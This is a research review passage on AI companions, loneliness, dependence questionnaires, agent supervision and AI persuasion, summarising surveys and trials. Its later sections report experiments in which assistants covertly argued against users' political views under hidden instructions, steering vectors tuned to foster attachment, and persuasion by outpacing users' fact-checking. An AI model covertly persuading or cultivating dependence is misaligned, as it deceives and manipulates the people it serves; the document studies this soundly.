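The researchers found a similar contrast for self-disclosure, which usually goes with greater well-being in human relationships. Among people who named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, those more willing to confide in it reported lower well-being (a slope of about −0.30). Among everyone else, those more willing to do so reported slightly higher well-being (0.08). This result is less certain than the general one because it rests on about 133 people and was not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions. Of the most personal conversations in the donated chats, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18.0% concerned suicidal thoughts, so people may confide more because they are already unhappy.

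People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but there was no clear sign that this made up for the relationships they lacked. Seeking companionship was not associated with a noticeably larger drop in well-being for them than for people with more friends, and the researchers' tests suggested that any such difference was too small to matter.

Character.AI users are also only some of the people who use AI socially. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of 467 such people in the United States and Britain, 74.9% named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT as their companion, and 19.7% named a dedicated companion app.

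### Loneliness as a cause and as an effect

The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests cause and effect. The paper itself makes no causal claim, because a survey taken at one time can't show whether companions make people lonely or lonely people seek out companions (reverse causation).

A survey that compares chatbot users with non-users can make chatbots appear to cause loneliness when lonely people are just more likely to use them. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 are lonely and that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Twenty of the lonely people use a chatbot for company, as do five of the others. A survey would find that 80% of users are lonely, compared with 40% of non-users, and it would look as if chatbots had doubled the rate of loneliness.

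Something else may also cause both loneliness and AI use. When Ruth moved to a new city, she lost daily contact with her friends and had more free evenings. She might have become lonelier and started talking to an AI in the same month without either causing the other.

Researchers can partly untangle these possibilities by surveying the same people repeatedly. If L is loneliness, C is chatbot use and t is the number of the survey, a simple version of the analysis uses two equations:

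L(t+1) = a·L(t) + b·C(t) + other influences

C(t+1) = c·C(t) + d·L(t) + other influences

If b is positive, people who use chatbots more at one survey are lonelier at the next than their earlier loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other.

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) surveyed 2,149 people (PsyPost, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*) in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*).

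Folk and Dunn found that loneliness and chatbot use predicted each other, but on different measures. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Chatbot use may affect how isolated people feel without changing their relationships much. The single question may also pick up passing moods. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory and did not test a prediction fixed in advance. Repeated surveys also can't rule out that an event between them, such as a break-up, affected both loneliness and chatbot use.

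One explanation from Folk and Dunn is that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this among Character.AI users. They surveyed 1,182 people, and 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described the chatbots in companionship terms had risen from 173 to 217, so some people who start with other purposes may drift into companionship.

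At the follow-up, heavier users spent less time with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an estimate of about −0.02 for the indirect link between heavy use and well-being, so a large difference in chatbot use goes with a very small difference in well-being through time spent with others. The order of events is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the follow-up, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. For example, someone whose friends had moved away could have turned to the chatbot afterwards.

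Nearly 63% of the original participants did not complete the follow-up, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Those who returned tended to use chatbots less intensively and to have lower well-being at the start. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it can't show what happened to the people who left. Randomised trials deal with reverse causation more directly because researchers decide who uses a chatbot.

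### Grief after an update

Knox and colleagues predicted that users would grieve if a company changed or withdrew a companion. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues tested this idea by analysing 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika's makers suddenly removed erotic role-play after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than the previous model.

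Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. More posts expressed sadness or anger about a loss, and some users wrote that their companion was gone or had become someone else. Among these posts about loss, about 20% in the Replika community and about 15% in the ChatGPT community also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed", though these words are not diagnoses.

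Reverse causation is less of a problem here than in the surveys. The companies changed their products for their own reasons, and the mood on Reddit shifted soon afterwards, so the updates very probably caused the shift. It is harder to say how widespread the grief was, because enthusiasts are more likely to join such communities and upset people may post more than contented ones. Some of the anger about GPT-5 could also have come from people who thought it was worse at their work, although that explains the posts about loss less well.

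The reaction was stronger among Replika users, which is consistent with the app's focus on intimacy. But the updates also differed. OpenAI had announced its change in advance, while Replika's makers abruptly removed a function, which some users took as a romantic rejection. De Freitas says attachment can make people more resilient and doesn't consider it a problem in itself. He thinks the danger is that it leaves them vulnerable to a company's decisions.

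### What people write about supervising an agent

For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned the agent OpenClaw between January and April 2026. A language model selected those in which people described using OpenClaw themselves, then identified what mattered to each writer and whether the agent had provided it. This left 73,093, and in 54.6% of them the agent had provided what mattered to the writer.

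The rate depended heavily on what the post was about. Among posts that described a consequence of using the agent, it was 67.7% in posts about how well a task had gone, 29.4% in posts about the work of supervising the agent, and lowest, at 10.7%, in posts about risk. In the risk posts that the researchers read closely, people mostly worried about the access they had granted and did not report damage.

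Ma and colleagues also read 240 excerpts closely. Some bear on the prediction that people will give up control gradually. Satisfied users kept giving the agent access to more, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Others became more careful, and some went back to checking the work themselves because a failed run could look the same as a successful one. When an agent kept failing, people usually switched models or expected less of it and carried on.

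Several users objected to approval requests that came at the wrong moment or repeated questions the users had already answered. Rules set in advance caused less trouble. One user had a standing rule that the agent could not send anything without human approval, and otherwise took no part in the work. People also paid for activity they hadn't asked for. One user discovered that the agent was using an expensive model for 48 "heartbeats" a day, which checked whether anything was scheduled.

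The excerpts show that these things happen but not how often, and one person may have written many of the posts. People who have stopped checking an agent are unlikely to post about the mistakes they miss, so this method tends to overlook excessive cognitive reliance. The coding scheme had no category for emotional reliance, so the study can't show whether people who are fond of an agent give it more access than people who just find it useful.

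### Whether the questionnaires measure dependence

Several of these studies refer to "dependence", and researchers have developed questionnaires to measure it or something close to it. The LLM-D12, which its developers tested on 526 people in Britain, has six items on instrumental dependency and six on relational dependency. The relational items include seeing the model as a companion or as sentient, but a person can think a chatbot is sentient without depending on it or even using it often.

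The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) measures emotional bonds. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, began by interviewing 52 people in China who had an emotional relationship with an AI. They turned what they heard into questionnaire items and gave these to 673 Chinese users. They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, to reduce the list to 20 items in four groups:

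- emotional realism, which is the belief that the emotional connection with the AI is genuine
- separation anxiety, which is distress at losing access to the AI
- emotional investment, which is a tendency to confide in it
- romantic intimacy, which covers romantic fantasies and experiences

People who agree with one item in the inventory tend to agree with the rest. Scores also differ between groups that ought to differ. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.23 for people who considered their AI a tool or assistant, 3.59 for those who considered it a confidant, and 4.17 for those who considered it a friend, partner or relative. These results suggest that the HAABI measures closeness. They don't show that closeness is harmful, and Chen and colleagues present the inventory as neutral on that question. People with higher scores were more likely to say that the AI gave their lives meaning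 or made them optimistic (a correlation of 0.53). The score was also more closely related to the share of conversations that were emotional (0.44) than to daily time spent (0.27).

Addiction involves more than closeness. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, for instance, requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other activities and continues despite the damage, so much that it seriously impairs their life. A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026 considered 12 studies and found that they did not establish true attachment or addiction to AI. This leaves open whether some users are addicted, but it means that a high score on a dependence questionnaire isn't a diagnosis.

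Defenders of the concept can point to people who describe the missing symptoms. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports on an analysis of 334 posts and comments from 14 online communities. Users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts and that they had tried to quit and failed. The researchers selected these posts for their relevance, so the posts show that some people have such experiences but not how many. Defenders can also cite the reactions to the Replika and GPT-5 updates as evidence of distress at separation, which psychologists consider a sign of attachment. Dependence could also be harmful without being an addiction, for instance if someone can no longer make small decisions alone.

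These answers are reasonable, but they don't validate the scales. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* describes a study in which people with high scores for chatbot dependence reported more depression and anxiety, but the score wasn't significantly associated with overall mental well-being. Those who mainly used chatbots to look up information reported better outcomes. For them, a high score may have reflected frequent use of something helpful. To show that a scale measures dependence rather than ordinary enthusiasm, researchers would need to find that high scores predict problems such as failed attempts to cut down or neglected work and friendships.

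Agents make dependence harder to measure, because researchers often treat frequent contact as a sign of it. If an agent writes to its owner every evening without being prompted, she may talk to it daily without having decided to. Researchers would have to record who started each conversation. They could also look at what happens when an owner turns off the agent's unprompted messages. Repeatedly turning them back on after resolving not to would be better evidence of lost control than hours spent talking.

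## Experiments on reliance and loneliness

Randomised trials avoid the reverse causation that makes surveys hard to interpret, but their results depend on what the comparison group does. Talking to a chatbot might be better for someone than keeping a diary but worse than texting a fellow student. All the trials below tested chatbots or general AI assistants, and none compared them with an agent that messages people first or acts on their behalf.

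### Adjusting warmth inside a model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship. A developer would normally do this with a prompt, but users can undo a prompt by asking the chatbot to behave differently. The researchers instead changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They assembled pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. The relationship-seeking replies had features such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. From these pairs they trained a steering vector v, a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and less likely when subtracted. In each conversation, the program replaced the activations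 h at one layer of the model with

h + λv

where λ is the dose. The chatbot was warmest at λ = 1, coldest at λ = −1, and unchanged at λ = 0. When simulated users asked for a different manner, steered models shifted by less than 0.25 on a ten-point rating of relationship-seeking, while prompted models shifted by about 4 points.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, and 1,820 of them reached the last session. Participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person received one of five doses. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey a month later.

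Kirk and colleagues borrowed addiction research's distinction between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the desire to continue it. The two usually go together, but someone can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. The researchers measured liking by having people rate each conversation, and wanting by asking them each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. The table compares the warm chatbots (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0).

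| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm chatbots |
| Sad that the conversations had finished | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm chatbots |
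| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the start and end |

People therefore became sadder about losing the warm chatbots even as they enjoyed them less. Novelty also wears off in human relationships, but attachment between people normally deepens as the relationship brings benefits. With these chatbots, people felt less understood as the weeks passed.

For 23.0% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign of dependency forming. Some people would show this pattern by chance because ratings fluctuate, so the difference between conditions is more informative. Talking to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one produced about one additional case for every 23 people, or roughly four percentage points, but this result was only borderline significant. Among people who also discussed personal matters, there was one additional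 case for every 11.

Of the five doses of warmth tested, λ = 0.5 scored highest for engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship, while the warmest, λ = 1, put people off somewhat. The researchers also had a language model rate 100 AI models for relationship-seeking, and by that measure the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.28. Commercial chatbots may therefore be fairly close to the dose that produces the most attachment. But the trial tested nothing between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

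After four weeks, people who used warm chatbots were no better off than people who used cold ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness with social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). A change of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th or 54th percentile. Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

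The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for warmth, and left people 0.06 SD lower in emotional health. The difference in emotional health may be a missed benefit more than a harm. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed policy for a month improved, while those who discussed personal matters stayed about the same. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single-session and month-long trials.

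The trial gives good evidence that a chatbot's warm manner increases attachment over a month without improving well-being, at least compared with a deliberately cold manner. It gives weaker evidence of compulsion. Participants were paid and talked on a fixed schedule, so how often they returned doesn't show how much they wanted to. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when the study was ending. The researchers also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% did, but the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly on average. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after that trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

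### Assigned conditions and chosen hours

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and conversation type (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. In their questionnaire, emotional dependence covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

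The table separates the effects of these assignments from the correlation with time spent. The figures are regression coefficients, and the one in the last row is for an increase in daily time, so only its direction can be compared with the others.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Random assignment |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Random assignment |
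| Personal instead of open-ended conversation | +0.03 | −0.06 | Random assignment |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | Correlation |

The assigned conditions made little difference, but these estimates may be biased. They adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which the condition affected, since people talked longer by voice. Adjusting for something the assignment affected can reintroduce differences between groups that randomisation had removed.

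Reports of the trial often emphasise the last row, which shows that heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but, as in the repeated surveys, something that happened during the month could have affected both loneliness and use.

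Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused these changes.

### Stumbling into emotional reliance

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that most people who turn to an AI for comfort didn't set out to do so. They compare this to workplace friendships, which often begin with a shared task. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email and mention how upset she is with her colleague. If the reply is warmer than she expected, she thinks better of the AI as a source of support and is more likely to confide in it again. Shi and colleagues call this "path dependence", meaning that earlier choices make similar ones more likely later.

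For the first step, they cite an analysis of an AI companion community on Reddit, where many users had not been looking for a companion. They also cite a survey in which about 25% of US users had turned to AI for emotional support, although only about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve it. These figures show that many people occasionally seek support from general-purpose systems, but not that they first used those systems for a task.

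For the second step, they use further results from the trial by Fang and colleagues. At the start and end of the 28 days, participants said whether they would rather confide in a person or an AI.

| Assigned conversation | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

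Because the researchers assigned the topics, the contrast between personal and non-personal conversation is good evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to do so again. It is weaker evidence that people who start by using a chatbot for tasks drift into confiding in it. The people who changed most had been told to discuss personal matters, while those whose conversations most resembled everyday questions to an assistant hardly changed. However, preferences did shift in the open-ended group, which comes closest to ordinary use. To test for this drift, researchers would need to follow people who began with tasks and see how many moved on to personal matters.

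A change in preference also differs from dependence. The personal group's preferences shifted most towards AI, but this group scored lower on emotional dependence than the open-ended group. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour. For example, someone who says she would rather confide in an AI may still phone her sister.

### A fellow student or a supportive chatbot

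Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot with a human stranger in a two-week trial of 296 first-semester students, described in UBC's *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Every day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, a second chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and a third wrote a single sentence in a journal. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the trial and on day 15.

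Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted another student, and by around 2% both among those who talked to the chatbot, Sam, and among those who wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the 9% drop was statistically significant. Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but this did not lead to less loneliness.

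Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of sympathetic replies can't explain the result. But the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people also need to give support in order to feel that they matter. A fellow student can also offer practical things, such as an invitation to a study group, and a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*).

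The comparison wasn't quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Petrova also notes that most of the students were not very lonely at the start. Dunn thinks that AI companions might do more for people with few chances to meet anyone, such as isolated older adults. The trial did not find that the chatbot made students lonelier, but with about 100 students in each group, it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD.

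### A daily personal conversation in France

A much larger trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the economics network CESifo, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the total sample as 12,365 people.

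The people asked to talk to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the comparison group. They ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so users' enjoyment is a poor guide to whether the habit is good for them.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the researchers' plan written before the main trial, included reasons to expect either result. Talking through a problem with an AI might help people cope and encourage them to see others, but it might also make them dwell on the problem or give them a convenient substitute for company. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce a grievance and leave someone less inclined to call a friend or go out to dinner.

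The effects were in the same direction across the outcomes, but they may have been small. According to the plan, a final sample of 8,000 would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 SD, so a statistically significant result in such a trial can still be hard to notice in one person's life. The researchers didn't see the conversations and relied on participants to record how often they had them. The comparison group also had no daily task. If another group had written about their worries every day, the trial could have shown whether the AI or the daily attention to personal problems caused the harm.

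These results concern people who were asked to confide in an AI, so they don't show what happens to people who mainly use one for work.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach and asked existing ChatGPT users to stop. Their 625 US participants had been using it for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319, the comparison group, to give them up for one day. Asking both groups to abstain made it less likely that the groups would drop out at different rates or that participants would report what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

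A browser extension blocked 36 addresses belonging to AI services. It also checked each person's ChatGPT history, which covered all their devices, for messages sent during the ban. The researchers surveyed participants five times between the start and the end of the ban. On most other days, they asked participants how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working.

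For 84.4% of participants, productivity was the most frequent purpose for using AI or tied for it. Relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations collected. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the fourteen-day group changed from its starting point than the one-day group did.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes (p = 0.028) |
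| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Daily number of social interactions | +0.15 | Yes |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The average difference between the groups in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but the gap widened significantly over the two weeks. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or general psychological well-being, so the benefits seem to have been limited to people's social lives.

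When the abstainers described how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of their answers mentioned an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. In 7.7%, people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe. Others said they were less distracted or had more free time. In an exploratory analysis, people who socialised more in the first week, or were more satisfied with their social lives, tended to be less lonely at the end. This is consistent with contact reducing loneliness, but the researchers did not randomise contact itself.

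People who had had a ChatGPT account longer benefited more from stopping, but how much time they spent on AI each day made no difference to the benefit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of the day. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

Two weeks after the ban ended, the fourteen-day group was still 0.16 SD less lonely. This is harder to explain if AI use itself keeps people apart, because they had resumed using AI by then. They reported using it less than the comparison group did, but ChatGPT's records for the people who shared them showed no significant difference. Some may have rebuilt habits of asking other people, and some may also have reported less loneliness because they wanted to feel that two weeks without AI had been worthwhile.

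The main result is modest and somewhat fragile. The effect was much smaller than the 0.3 SD the sample was planned to detect, and chance often inflates significant estimates in such cases. More people dropped out of the one-day group (25.7%) than the fourteen-day group (14.1%), which was offered a bonus of $80 rather than about $6. Correcting for the difference in dropout gave similar results. Nearly a fifth of the people who stayed in the fourteen-day group to the end broke the ban at some point, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of stopping completely. Participants also knew which group they were in, and daily questions about socialising may have encouraged some abstainers to socialise more.

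### Delegated tasks and lost conversations

This trial comes closer than any other to measuring what delegation does to people's social lives, because its participants mostly used AI to get things done, while the other trials tested chatbots as conversation partners. Zhao and colleagues considered whether an efficient assistant could free up time for other people or remove occasions for talking to them. Their results favour the second. Suppose Ruth wants to know what interviewers in her field ask. With ChatGPT, she has an answer in a minute. Without it, she might ask a colleague, who tells her about his own interview and suggests lunch.

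An agent could take over many more of these exchanges. It could book the restaurant, answer a neighbour's message and settle a date with Ruth's sister, but Ruth would then lose the small conversations those tasks involve. An agent might also free up time for her by doing an hour's paperwork while she is out with friends.

The trial can't show which effect is larger, because it didn't compare a chatbot with an agent or vary how much a system did by itself. It also removed every use of AI at once, from writing help to personal conversations, so the fall in loneliness can't be attributed to delegated tasks alone. And it included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Those who relied on AI most may have refused, and someone whose agent manages their email would probably want more money.

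The measures of social contact would also need to change. A questionnaire can count how many people someone dealt with, but an agent may exchange ten messages with a friend in its owner's name. The friend would think they had been in touch with the owner, even though the owner had spoken to nobody.

### Relief today and loneliness next month

Short experiments often have more positive results. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested chatbots given different instructions. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, reports that an unhelpful chatbot had no effect on loneliness and a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly. One 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced it about as much as talking to a person. The researchers also found reduced loneliness when people had such a conversation every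 day for a week.

These findings are compatible with the longer trials. A person can feel less lonely just after a conversation and be no less lonely a fortnight later, as happened with mood in the Canadian trial. The conversation may also replace something better. Suppose that talking to a companion lowers Ruth's loneliness by 10 points for two hours every evening. Over a week, that adds up to 140 point-hours of relief. But because she talks to the companion, she skips a weekly dinner with a colleague that would have lowered her loneliness by 3 points during all 112 waking hours of the week, or 336 point-hours. Every conversation helps, and the week as a whole is lonelier. (The numbers are invented.)

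Conversations with a companion chatbot would be a gain for a user who would otherwise have spent those evenings alone. That may be why a companion could suit an isolated older person better than a student surrounded by possible friends. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined, though the decline could have had other causes.

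The longer trials disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compared chatbot use with different alternatives. Students using Sam did no better than students writing a journal, and worse than students texting each other. The French participants did worse than people who carried on as usual, and the ChatGPT users did better after they stopped. Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference in social health, but they compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so both groups gave up the same few minutes a day to a chatbot. The year-long survey by Folk and Dunn and the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with AI replacing human company, but can't show that it does.

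The trials give reasonable evidence that chatbots bring short-term relief, but none of the longer ones found that general-purpose chatbots reduced loneliness compared with not using AI. Any harm they found was small or of uncertain size. No trial lasted longer than about a month, and most enrolled ordinary adults or students, so they can't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people or effects that take years to develop. They also don't show what a system designed for therapy could do.

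### The missing trial

No trial appears to have randomised the features that turn a chatbot into an agentic companion. Such a trial would use one model with one personality and switch persistent memory, proactive contact and tools on or off separately, making eight versions. A ninth group with no chatbot would show whether even the version with none of these features is better than nothing.

Kirk and colleagues have already tested part of this by giving half of their participants a model that had summaries of their earlier conversations. People noticed, rating this model's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without summaries. But memory had no effect on how much they liked the model or on their psychosocial health. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI seem slightly more conscious (4.5 points). Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit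 memory in emotional conversations because they think it speeds up attachment. These results are some evidence against memory having that effect.

Memory might matter more in an agent than in the model that trial tested, which could use what it remembered only after the person started a session. An agent with a heartbeat could remember Ruth's interview and write on Thursday evening to ask how it went. With tools, it could also find another vacancy and apply for her. A trial that tested each feature alone could miss the effects of combining them.

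Testing how features combine takes many more people than testing one feature. A trial would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between participants with and without one feature. It would need about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting that memory's effect is 0.10 SD larger when proactive contact is also on. Adjusting for participants' loneliness at the start would reduce both figures considerably.

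Participants would have to be free to choose how much they used the system over several months. Researchers could then record signs of reliance, such as who started each conversation and how often people checked the agent's work. They would also need to measure the time people spent with others in person, separately from messages that the agent sent for them. If critics of proactive contact are right, the groups that receive unprompted messages should talk to the system more and see less of other people. If the time that tools save outweighs the conversations they replace, the groups with tools should see more of other people.

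Giving agents tools would create an ethical problem, because an agent could harm people who never agreed to take part, such as Ruth's sister. Requiring approval for outgoing messages would protect them, but the trial would then test agents at a lower autonomy level than many people use. The researchers would also need a way to spot participants in distress, such as the continuous monitoring and harm-reporting button that Kirk and colleagues used.

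Researchers could start with a cheaper experiment that borrows the design of Zhao and colleagues. They could recruit people who already run a personal agent and, for a random half of them, switch off the agent's unprompted messages for two weeks, leaving its memory and tools unchanged. OpenClaw owners can already disable the "Proactive check" job, so this would need little new software. The results would apply only to people who had chosen to run an agent, but any difference between the two groups in loneliness, or in how often owners initiated contact with the agent, would probably be due to the messages.

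## Experiments on manipulation and persuasion

Critics of agentic companions expect that a system that knows a person, stays with her for months and acts on her behalf will influence her more than a single conversation could. Researchers have tested parts of this. Every experiment with human participants described here used a chatbot, and the one study of proactive agents used language models to simulate users.

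### One conversation with a stranger

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare and earned bonuses for persuading people. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI by about 21p.

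AI's advantage probably comes from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far it shifted people's views than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. An argument that seems to offer reasons can therefore still bypass someone's judgment if the reasons arrive faster than the person can check them.

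AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

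Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion in everyday use. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the assistant without that instruction, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

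Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point shift could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although the covert argument's effect on the full three-question scale was just statistically significant.

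One reason for the small effect is that the assistant seldom had an opening. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had reached only a third of the group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. But lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected opinion only through those arguments, its effect on the people it reached was about

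0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings heard over twice as many arguments as those with few, yet moved no further. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was building up.

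Timing may account for some of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it, but a covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, though the researchers did not randomise who had one.

The covert group also rated the assistant slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that told its assistant to argue harder or more often would probably persuade more people, but more of them would notice.

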